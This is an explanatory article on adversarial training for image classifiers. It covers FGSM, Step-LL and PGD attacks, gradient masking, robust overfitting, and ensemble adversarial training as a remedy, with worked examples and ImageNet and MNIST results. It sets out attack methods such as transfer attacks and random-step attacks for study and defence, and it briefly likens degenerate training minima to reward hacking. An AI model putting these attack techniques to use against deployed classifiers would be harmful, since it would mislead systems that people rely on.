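# Ensemble adversarial training and noise before attack optimisation: two ways to reduce overfitting to specific attacks

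## Adversarial training and robustness that holds against only one attack

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning classifiers, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel an adversarial example, a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small to see. In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack against the model and trains the model on the adversarial examples this produces, with their correct labels. The resulting robustness often holds only against the attack used in training. The model may still fail when an attacker takes more steps, computes the changes on another model, or rotates the image.

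Two modifications of adversarial training address this problem. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proposed adding adversarial examples computed on several other, already trained models to the training data. A second family of methods shifts the input by a random amount before the attack computes its gradient. How much either can help depends on why the model became robust to only one attack.

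### Adversarial examples, attackers and measures

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It returns a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as the scores move away from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to x gives, for each number in x, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly.

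A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows. The usual threat model limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any one coordinate, to a perturbation budget ε, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. With ε = 8/255, each pixel value may change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes over all coordinates and the ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, so budgets in those norms let an attacker make large changes to a few pixels.

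Tramèr and colleagues sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the architecture, training data, training procedure and final parameters, and can therefore compute the target's gradients. A transfer attacker lacks the parameters, so they train a local model, attack it, and submit the results to the target. This works because different models often misclassify the same adversarial example, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A query-based attacker can also send inputs to the target and observe its outputs. If those outputs include class scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes white-box access as the hardest scenario for a defence. A white-box attack can still be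 weak, though, because access to gradients helps only when the gradients are informative.

Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. ImageNet contains far more photographs, at higher resolution, usually in 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack, and robust error is the remainder. Clean accuracy, also called standard accuracy, is the percentage of unaltered test images classified correctly. ImageNet papers often also report top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class is not among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

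Each robust accuracy is measured against one attack at one budget. It is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

### The min-max objective and its approximation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

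$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation searches for parameters θ that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over images and labels drawn from the data distribution D. A model whose inner maximum is close to zero on every input resists any attack algorithm that stays within the perturbation budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) counts methods based on this objective among the most successful defences.

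The objective mentions no particular attack. One enters when somebody has to compute the inner maximum. The loss of a deep network is not concave in δ: it has many separate local maxima, and a method that follows the gradient uphill reaches one of them with no guarantee that it is the highest. Training therefore puts the output of some attack A in place of the true maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, A(x;\theta), y)\big]$$

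A returns an allowed point, so the loss there cannot exceed the true maximum. The training loss therefore understates the worst case by an unknown amount that depends on both A and the model it attacks.

Mądry and colleagues argued that the gap is small for a good enough attack. They took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, started a multi-step attack from 100,000 random points around each image, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a model robust to their attack would be robust to any attack that relies only on gradients. They conceded that there might be isolated higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find. Danskin's theorem, which they cite to justify training on the worst point, assumes a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximiser. Neither condition holds for their networks, so the evidence that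 the method still lowers the adversarial loss is experimental.

### FGSM, Step-LL and PGD

The first attacks were too slow to train on. Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial examples in 2013, found them with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that had to solve a separate problem for each image. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

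$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by the sum of each δᵢ times the corresponding entry of the gradient. This sum is largest when every coordinate changes by the maximum allowed amount, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative.

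An image has three pixels, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), and a classifier computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.8 and answers "cat" when s is positive. The score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the classifier answers "cat", which we assume is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), is 0.51, and its gradient is about (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40), with signs (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the image to (0.4, 0.3, 0.7). The new score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.2, the loss rises to 0.80, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". Of the eight ways to move each pixel up or down by 0.1, this is the only one that pushes the score below zero.

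The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the average size of a weight (2) times the number of pixels (3). Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this product. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. With weights of the same average size, changing each coordinate by about 0.0001 in the harmful direction would lower the score just as much, because the small effects add up.

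FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier like this one. For a deep network it only approximates the worst case, but it takes little enough computation to use in training. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training with FGSM cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on images with random noise of the same size and no gradient step. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise, because random changes mostly cancel out in the score. The later methods that add noise before an attack therefore keep the gradient step.

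Kurakin and colleagues adapted the single step to ImageNet. Their variant, the single-step least-likely class method (Step-LL), moves the image towards the class that the model considers least likely, y_LL:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

The minus sign lowers the loss for the wrong class. If there are only two classes and the model classifies the image correctly, the step is identical to FGSM. With 1,000 classes, it addresses the inner maximisation only indirectly, but Tramèr and colleagues report that Kurakin's group found it the most effective attack for adversarial training on ImageNet.

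Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

If a coordinate falls outside the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, the projection Π moves it to the nearest end. Mądry and colleagues start the process from a random point within the budget. An attacker can repeat it from several random points, called restarts, and keep the most damaging result. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps, so each update of the model needed seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the update itself. FGSM training needs two in total, which explains much of the interest in making single-step training work.

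Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD with ε = 8/255, shows how much a reported accuracy depends on the test:

| Attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A second copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
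| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

Their MNIST network loses accuracy more slowly, from 95.6% against FGSM to 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. These declines are moderate, and the networks keep real robustness under the paper's strongest tests, whereas other models lose nearly all their accuracy when the attack changes. Because one attack may miss adversarial examples that another finds, many evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020.

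### Three ways in which robustness can depend on the attack

When an attack uses the model's own gradients, training can lower the loss by changing those gradients so that the attack lands on harmless points while harmful ones remain within the perturbation budget. This is called gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues saw the result in networks trained on FGSM with a large ε, which fitted the FGSM examples but had no robustness against PGD. When ε was small, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same points as PGD, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train on. When robustness collapses suddenly partway through single-step training, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. An attack with more steps, a random start, or gradients from another model can reveal the masking.

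Tramèr and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on FGSM examples of MNIST digits and then attacked it with FGSM examples from several undefended networks. Its error was 9.8% on examples from one architecture and 29.3% on examples from another, although the attack formula was the same. Masked gradients in the target cannot explain this difference, because a transfer attack never uses the target's gradients. The network had learned to handle perturbations from some models better than those from others.

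The last two rows of the table above show a larger difference of this sort. Adversarial examples from a conventionally trained copy barely affected the CIFAR-10 network, while those from an adversarially trained copy lowered its accuracy by 23 percentage points. A developer who tested only with examples from conventionally trained models would have concluded that the network was almost immune to transferred attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found the same tendency across 36 architectures, with adversarially trained models consistently producing examples that transferred better.

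A model can resist every ℓ∞ attack within its budget and still fail when the attacker makes another kind of change. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that small rotations and translations are enough to reduce the accuracy of ordinary classifiers significantly. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested whether ℓ∞ training protects against such changes. Their ℓ∞-trained MNIST model had 91.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ noise, but only 0.2% when the attacker could choose for each image between that noise and a small rotation and shift (up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels). For CIFAR-10, the figures were 71.0% and 8.7%. A CIFAR-10 model trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy against ℓ∞ noise.

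Tramèr and Boneh also constructed a simple classification task in which no model can be robust to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with high probability. There are also d weak features, each with variance 1 and mean ηy, where d is large and η is small and shrinks as 1/√d. Suppose that d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is safe from ℓ∞ noise of any size below 1, but an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip that feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that adds up the weak features gets a sum of about 200 for the positive class, and the same ℓ1 budget changes it by at most 2. But ℓ∞ noise of 0.04 on every weak feature takes the sum to about −200. They prove that every classifier for this task, averaged over the two attacks, is wrong at least half the time. They add that the task is much simpler than real image data,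 so the proof does not show that image classifiers have the same limit.

Experiments on larger images found a similar but less absolute pattern. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested 32 attacks of five types on a 100-class part of ImageNet. Training against strong elastic deformations, which warp the image smoothly, generally raised accuracy against those deformations and lowered it against every other type. Training against ℓ2 attacks carried over better to other types. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the rest. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), much the same group then tested existing defences on attacks absent from their training and found little robustness. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models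 on an ℓ∞ attack and tests them on 23 types of perturbation, because a deployed system will meet types that its developers did not choose.

A model can have more than one of these problems, and which one is visible depends on the test. Mądry and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with PGD and reported that it also resisted large ℓ2 perturbations, which suggested robustness to a type of change outside its training. Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture, added gradient-free attacks to the test, and found 11.3% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations less than half the largest size in the earlier test. The network's first layer filtered out pixel values below a threshold, so a black pixel gave PGD no gradient to follow, even though a large enough change to that pixel would have affected the answer.

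### Robust overfitting

"Overfitting" also has a separate meaning in this literature. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a point in adversarial training, the robust loss on training images keeps falling while the robust error on test images rises. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with PGD and ε = 8/255, robust test error was 43.2% shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) and 51.4% at the end of training. On ImageNet, it rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%.

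In robust overfitting, the attack is the same in training and testing, and only the images differ. A model tied to one attack, by contrast, may fail against a different attack even on its own training images. Rice and colleagues use this difference to tell robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting. Running a stronger attack on the training set reveals catastrophic overfitting, but detecting robust overfitting requires images outside that set. They also observed robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting in a network trained with FGSM from random starting points. It never collapsed against PGD, but its robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Stopping training early was the most dependable remedy they found, and most regularisation and data-augmentation methods added little to that.

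## How single-step adversarial training weakens its own attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, after earlier work had tried it only on small datasets. The resulting network resisted single-step attacks, and they inferred that it would also resist attackers without access to its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues tested the same network and found that it was vulnerable to such attackers, because the training had caused gradient masking.

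### An ImageNet model that resisted single-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, on batches of 32 images, replacing 16 in each batch with Step-LL examples computed using the network's current parameters. Networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that ε, so the researchers drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

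At ε = 16, Step-LL reduced the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 from 78.4% to 29.5%. It barely affected the adversarially trained network, which had 77.6% accuracy on clean images and 73.9% on Step-LL examples. But an iterative version of Step-LL, which takes 20 steps of one brightness level each, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5% and the undefended network's to 0.7%, so the training gave almost no protection against an attacker who could compute 20 gradients. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took much more computation and brought no benefit.

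They still expected the network to resist transfer attacks, because it resisted single-step attacks, and iterative attacks, which did defeat it, transferred badly between models. Of the single-step FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from different random starting parameters, compared with 13% for iterative Step-LL. They concluded that the poor transfer of iterative examples gave "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks. However, all four networks in their transfer experiment were undefended. They had measured the adversarially trained network's resistance to single-step attacks on examples computed from its own gradients, but a transfer attacker would use another model's gradients.

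Another result from Kurakin and colleagues already suggested a problem with the single-step attack. When they trained with FGSM instead of Step-LL, the network correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM examples at ε = 8 but only 76.6% of clean images, so the attack was helping the classifier. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and they believed the perturbation was predictable enough for the network to recover the label from it. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the correct label, which is one reason they preferred Step-LL.

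*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct label, and proposed another explanation for it. In networks trained on single-step examples, the gradients at a clean image and at its perturbed version were slightly negatively correlated for some small values of ε. A step along the clean image's gradient could then lower the loss instead of raising it, which would make the attack fail even if the perturbation carried no information about the label.

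### Two minima of the single-step objective

Single-step adversarial training minimises the average loss on FGSM examples, L(θ, x_FGSM, y). The parameters θ determine how the network classifies x_FGSM. They also determine where x_FGSM lies, because the attack follows the network's gradient. Each update holds the current adversarial examples fixed, but the next batch comes from the updated network. Over many updates, training can therefore lower the loss either by improving the classifier or by weakening the attack.

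Tramèr and colleagues expressed this as two different minima, both available to a sufficiently flexible network. In the first, the network is robust, and no point within the budget has a high loss:

$$L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|x^{\text{adv}}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

In the second, the loss at the FGSM example is far below the maximum:

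$$L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x^{\text{adv}}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y)$$

At this minimum, which they call degenerate, FGSM's linear approximation fails, so the attack misses the points where the loss is high. Training reaches the robust minimum only by correcting the network's answers throughout the allowed region, whereas the degenerate one requires only that the slope at x point somewhere harmless. A linear classifier cannot do this because its score has the same slope everywhere, so the argument applies only to flexible networks.

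Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. Their argument establishes that such a minimum exists, but experiments are needed to determine whether training ends up near it.

### An example with one pixel

Suppose that an image has a single pixel, which the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1, so that ε = 1. The loss after the change is

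$$L(\delta) = \frac{(1-\delta)^2}{4} + 0.1\,(1+\sin 10\delta)$$

The first term falls steadily from 1 at δ = −1 to 0 at δ = 1, so the dangerous changes are negative. The second term adds a ripple between 0 and 0.2.

The slope of the loss is −(1 − δ)/2 + cos 10δ. At δ = 0, the first term contributes −0.5 and the ripple contributes +1, so the slope is +0.5. FGSM uses only the sign of the slope and moves the full distance to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.05. At δ = −1 the loss is 1.15, more than twenty times as large. Without the ripple, which never adds more than 0.2 to the loss, the slope at 0 would have been −0.5 and FGSM would have moved to δ = −1, the worst point.

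During training, this image would contribute a loss of 0.05. It would contribute the same amount for a network whose loss was 0.05 across the whole range from −1 to 1. Unlike the first network, this one would be robust, but the single-step objective does not favour it.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a measure that can reveal the problem by comparing the actual loss with a straight-line approximation made at the original image. In the example, the line 0.35 + 0.5δ predicts a loss of 0.85 at δ = 1, but the actual loss is 0.05, so the linearisation error there is 0.80. The measure doesn't require a particular attack or an estimate of the true maximum. A defence that increases the linearisation error may stop single-step attacks without making the model more robust.

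### Measurements on ImageNet networks

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 and in an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained the same way. They could not compute the true maximum of the loss, so they used the loss reached by an iterative attack as a lower bound. They calculated the Step-LL loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss, averaged over 1,000 random test images. In the one-pixel example, this share would be 0.05/1.15, or about 4%.

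Adversarial training reduced the share from 19% to 7% for Inception v3 and from 17% to 8% for Inception ResNet v2. (The paper says Step-LL gets "within 19%" of the optimum loss, but 19% is the share itself.) Step-LL was therefore only a rough approximation of the worst case before adversarial training, and training on it made the approximation worse.

They also compared the directions of the single-step and multi-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the loss were linear, the two attacks would choose similar directions. The average similarity was 0.13 for the undefended Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one, so the single-step direction was almost unrelated to the direction in which the multi-step attack found a high loss.

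A single-step attack can also fail because the loss surface is flat around the image, leaving a gradient too small to be informative. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which classifiers trained on voting data became so confident that the computed gradients were exactly zero because floating-point numbers have limited precision. In the ImageNet network, by contrast, adversarial training made the loss surface near the images steeper, raising the average gradient norm, a measure of steepness, from 0.10 to 0.17. The problem there was that the slope was misleading, as in the one-pixel example.

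Plots of the loss around individual images are consistent with these averages. Tramèr and colleagues varied each image along the sign of the network's own gradient and along a perpendicular direction taken from another Inception network whose adversarial examples transferred well. The loss curved sharply close to the image, so its slope there was a poor guide to where the loss would be high further away.

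Another experiment used 500 correctly classified images. For each image, it searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that followed the gradient as closely as possible and changed the network's prediction. On the adversarially trained network, the search found none for about 80% of the images, even at the larger budgets, and at least 90 for most of the rest. For the images where it found none, the gradient was no longer a useful guide, which is consistent with the iterative attack's success on nearly every image.

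These measurements come from finished networks, whereas *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the loss during training. Early in single-step training, FGSM examples raised the loss about as much as PGD examples did. Later, PGD examples produced a much higher loss than FGSM examples at ε = 8/255, and the loss surface near the images became sharply curved. In networks trained on PGD examples, the two losses stayed close throughout. FGSM was therefore a reasonable approximation of the worst case at the start of single-step training, but became a poor one as the network adapted to it.

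### Attacks with another model's gradients

If the trained network's gradients are misleading, an attacker can do better with gradients from a network without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL examples on several models with ε = 16/256 and tested every model on all of them. The table shows some of the error rates on 10,000 test images, along with error rates for two other attacks. R+Step-LL takes a random step before its gradient step, and the two-step attack takes two gradient steps.

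| Network under attack | Step-LL, own gradients | Step-LL, gradients of Inception v4 | R+Step-LL, own gradients | Two-step attack, own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

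An undefended network is most vulnerable to examples computed from its own gradients, but the adversarially trained networks are more vulnerable to examples transferred from another network. After adversarial training, Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of its own Step-LL examples and 36.3% of those from Inception v4, an undefended network with a related architecture. The attack on its own gradients therefore added fewer than 5 percentage points of error, while the transferred attack added about 14.

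Adversarial training did provide some protection against transferred examples, reducing the error rate by 7.5 points from the undefended Inception v3's 43.8%. The reduction was 43 points against examples made from the network's own gradients, but this larger figure overstates how much the training improved robustness to single-step attacks in general.

### Why memorising the attack does not explain the result

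A network could have become robust to its own single-step examples by learning to recognise them. In that case, the attack would be as strong as before, and its examples should still fool other networks that had not learned to recognise them.

Tramèr and colleagues found that examples made with adversarially trained networks fooled other networks less often. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples from the undefended Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those from the adversarially trained version. Inception v4 had never trained on adversarial examples, so it cannot have learned to recognise these. Across the three undefended networks tested, replacing an undefended source with its adversarially trained counterpart lowered the error by between 5.7 and 8.1 percentage points. The adversarially trained networks were producing weaker examples, as expected at a degenerate minimum. If the gradient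 points to a harmless part of the image's surroundings, the resulting image is likely to be easier for other networks to classify too.

The pattern was less consistent when the target was also adversarially trained. Examples from the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 caused 35.9% error on the adversarially trained Inception v3, slightly more than the 35.2% caused by examples from the undefended Inception ResNet v2. Two networks with the same kind of training may share some weaknesses, which would offset the source network's poorer gradients.

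Label leaking does not explain the weak examples either. Kurakin and colleagues proposed that FGSM's perturbation passes the correct label to the network. Step-LL's perturbation cannot do this because it is computed without the correct label.

### R+FGSM, a random step before the gradient

Because the misleading curvature was concentrated close to the image, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that moves away from the image before computing the gradient. R+FGSM divides the budget ε into a random step of size α and a gradient step of size ε − α:

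$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

The first line draws a random number from a normal distribution for each coordinate and keeps only its sign, so every pixel value moves up or down by α with equal probability. The second line is an ordinary FGSM step from the new point. No coordinate can move by more than ε in total, and the attack still computes only one gradient. R+Step-LL is the same method with a step towards the least likely class.

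On a linear classifier, the random step would usually waste part of the perturbation budget. In the earlier three-pixel example, a gradient step of half the size lowers the score by 0.3 instead of 0.6, which is too little to change the classifier's answer. The random step uses the other half of the budget and, on average, does not change the score.

The one-pixel example shows why the random step can help when the loss is not linear. With α = 0.5, the attack first moves to −0.5 or +0.5. At −0.5, the slope is −0.75 + 0.28 = −0.47, so the gradient step continues to −1, where the loss is 1.15. At +0.5, the slope is −0.25 + 0.28 = +0.03, so the gradient step continues to +1, where the loss is 0.05. Half of all attempts reach the worst point, and the average loss is 0.60, compared with 0.05 for FGSM. An attack with two gradient steps of 0.5 never reaches the worst point, because the misleading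 slope at 0 moves it to +0.5 and the slope there moves it on to +1.

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues set α to half of ε. R+Step-LL raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for the two-step attack. Both attacks end with a gradient step, so the difference comes from the first step, where random signs worked better against this network than its own gradient at the image.

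The effect was weaker in Inception ResNet v2. Adding the random step raised the adversarially trained version's error from 21.4% to 37.5%, but the two-step attack raised it to 41.6%, so the network's gradient at the image was still more useful than a random direction. The undefended networks were also more vulnerable to R+Step-LL than to Step-LL, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth close to the data. But the two-step attack was by far the strongest of the three against undefended networks.

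R+Step-LL depends on useful gradients from the network under attack, and its examples transfer less well to other models. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error of 36.3% on Step-LL examples transferred from Inception v4, but 31.4% on R+Step-LL examples. R+Step-LL also produced lower error for every other pair of different models tested. One likely reason is that half of each perturbation is noise, which has no systematic effect on any model. An attacker relying on transfer would therefore do better to generate examples with plain Step-LL on an undefended network. A query-based attacker who sees class scores could estimate the gradient after a random step and use R+FGSM. R+FGSM can also supply training examples, but the results depend heavily on the sizes of the two steps.

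### Gradient masking in other defences

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, such as replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. It showed that transfer attacks can overcome these defences, and it also classed FGSM training with a small ε as gradient masking. A network trained with ε = 0.15 misclassified up to 71.25% of transferred adversarial examples, while one trained with ε = 0.3 resisted the attack.

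Training with a larger ε does not reliably fix this, however. The MNIST network of Tramèr and colleagues that had 29.3% error on transferred examples was also trained with ε = 0.3, and its error on its own FGSM examples was only 3.7%. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) explains the general reason. If a defence interferes with the computation of adversarial examples but does not correct the model's wrong predictions, examples computed on another model can still trigger them.

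Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish masking that a network learns during training, for which they cite Tramèr and colleagues, from masking caused by a defence's design. Rounding off pixel values or randomly transforming each image before classifying it can cause the second kind. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on this second kind, and their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

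They also list warning signs for evaluators. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack is probably failing to use the available information. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks show this sign. Another warning sign is a single-step attack that outperforms an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative search got stuck. The network of Kurakin and colleagues does not show this second sign when Step-LL is compared with the 20-step attack, which left only 1.5% accuracy. The masking in this network affected attacks that relied on the gradient at the original image, but an attack with enough steps could get past it.

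*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, lists masking as a recurring pitfall in evaluations. It cites work that attributes inflated results for TRADES, another adversarial training method, to masking caused by certain training settings.

### Input dropout on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the measurements on MNIST with four network architectures. They computed FGSM with the network's predicted class instead of the correct label, to prevent label leaking. FGSM training again weakened the FGSM attack. In two convolutional networks, the FGSM loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss fell from 17% in one and 25% in the other to 0% in both. In a fully connected network, it fell from 49% to 16%. That network stayed close to linear even after training, which left less room for the degenerate minimum.

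The remaining convolutional network had an input dropout layer, which randomly removes a fifth of the pixels from each image during training. To see whether this layer mattered, Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network with and without it:

| MNIST network after FGSM training | FGSM loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss | Error on FGSM | Error on R+FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| With input dropout | 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
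| Without input dropout | 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% |

An evaluator who used only FGSM would have chosen the network without dropout, which had less than half the error of the network with dropout under that attack. R+FGSM reversed the ranking. The random step barely changed the attack's success against the network with dropout, so the gradient at the image was about as useful to the attack as the gradient a short distance away.

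Tramèr and colleagues suggest that input dropout, which randomly removes pixels, makes the perturbations more varied during training, much as a random step before computing the gradient would. The benefit depended on the architecture, and input dropout helped the other three networks only marginally. It also slowed training considerably, and they left it out of their ImageNet experiments because earlier work had found that it significantly reduced accuracy on that dataset. Computing some of the training examples on other models worked better for those three networks, because the network in training cannot alter another model's gradients.

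## Ensemble adversarial training: the procedure and its guarantee

Single-step adversarial training can lower the loss by weakening the attack instead of improving the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues considered two existing ways to prevent this. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, which takes much more computation. Baluja and Fischer suggested training a separate network to generate the adversarial examples, but it would probably need careful tuning to keep it and the classifier from overpowering each other. Ensemble adversarial training is a simpler method that takes many of its adversarial examples from other, already trained models.

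### Examples that the network cannot weaken

Let φ stand for the parameters of another model, which stay fixed. Training on adversarial examples computed on that model means solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, A(x;\varphi), y)\big]$$

The attack now uses φ instead of θ, so updating the network does not change the examples. Training can therefore lower the loss on an example only by making the network classify it better. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as decoupling the generation of adversarial examples from the model being trained.

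In the earlier one-pixel example, a ripple in the network's loss sent FGSM to a harmless point. Suppose a fixed model has the same loss without the ripple, so FGSM on that model moves to the worst point, δ = −1. The network is then trained on an example where its loss is 1.15. Changing its own slope at 0 can't make that example easier, so the network has to correct its answer at δ = −1.

Decoupling stops the network from weakening the examples, but their strength still depends on how well they transfer from the fixed model to the network. Tramèr and colleagues argue that because adversarial examples transfer, those from another model approximate the inner maximum well. Their measurements suggest a looser approximation, since undefended networks misclassified far fewer transferred Step-LL examples than examples computed from the networks' own gradients.

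Examples from a fixed model also do not adapt as the network being trained changes. In the one-pixel example, the fixed model always gives the point δ = −1. A network with a low loss there but a high loss at δ = −0.6 would do well on the training example and remain vulnerable. An attack on the current network could find the new weak point if the network's gradients were still informative. Ensemble adversarial training keeps the current network as one of its sources, so it combines two imperfect kinds of example.

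### The training procedure

1. Choose one or more models that somebody has already trained for the same task, and freeze their parameters.
2. For each batch of images, pick one source at random from the fixed models and the network in training.
3. Use the source's gradients to compute Step-LL examples for half of the images in the batch.
4. Replace those images with their adversarial versions and keep the correct labels.
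5. Update the network in training on the mixed batch, and leave the fixed models unchanged.

With the current network as the only source, this is the ordinary adversarial training of Kurakin and colleagues.

Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks this way. They used Inception networks and ResNets, another family of convolutional networks. The ResNets had 50 or 101 layers. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

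| Network in training | Fixed models | Adversarial examples from the network's own gradients | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) | 1/3 | 280 epochs |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers), Inception ResNet v2 | 1/4 | 280 epochs |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 1/3 | 175 epochs |

Each set of fixed models includes one with the same architecture as the network in training, but with separate parameters. A batch of 16 contains eight clean images and eight adversarial examples, all eight from the same source. With three fixed models, an average of two adversarial examples per batch come from the network's own gradients and six from the fixed models.

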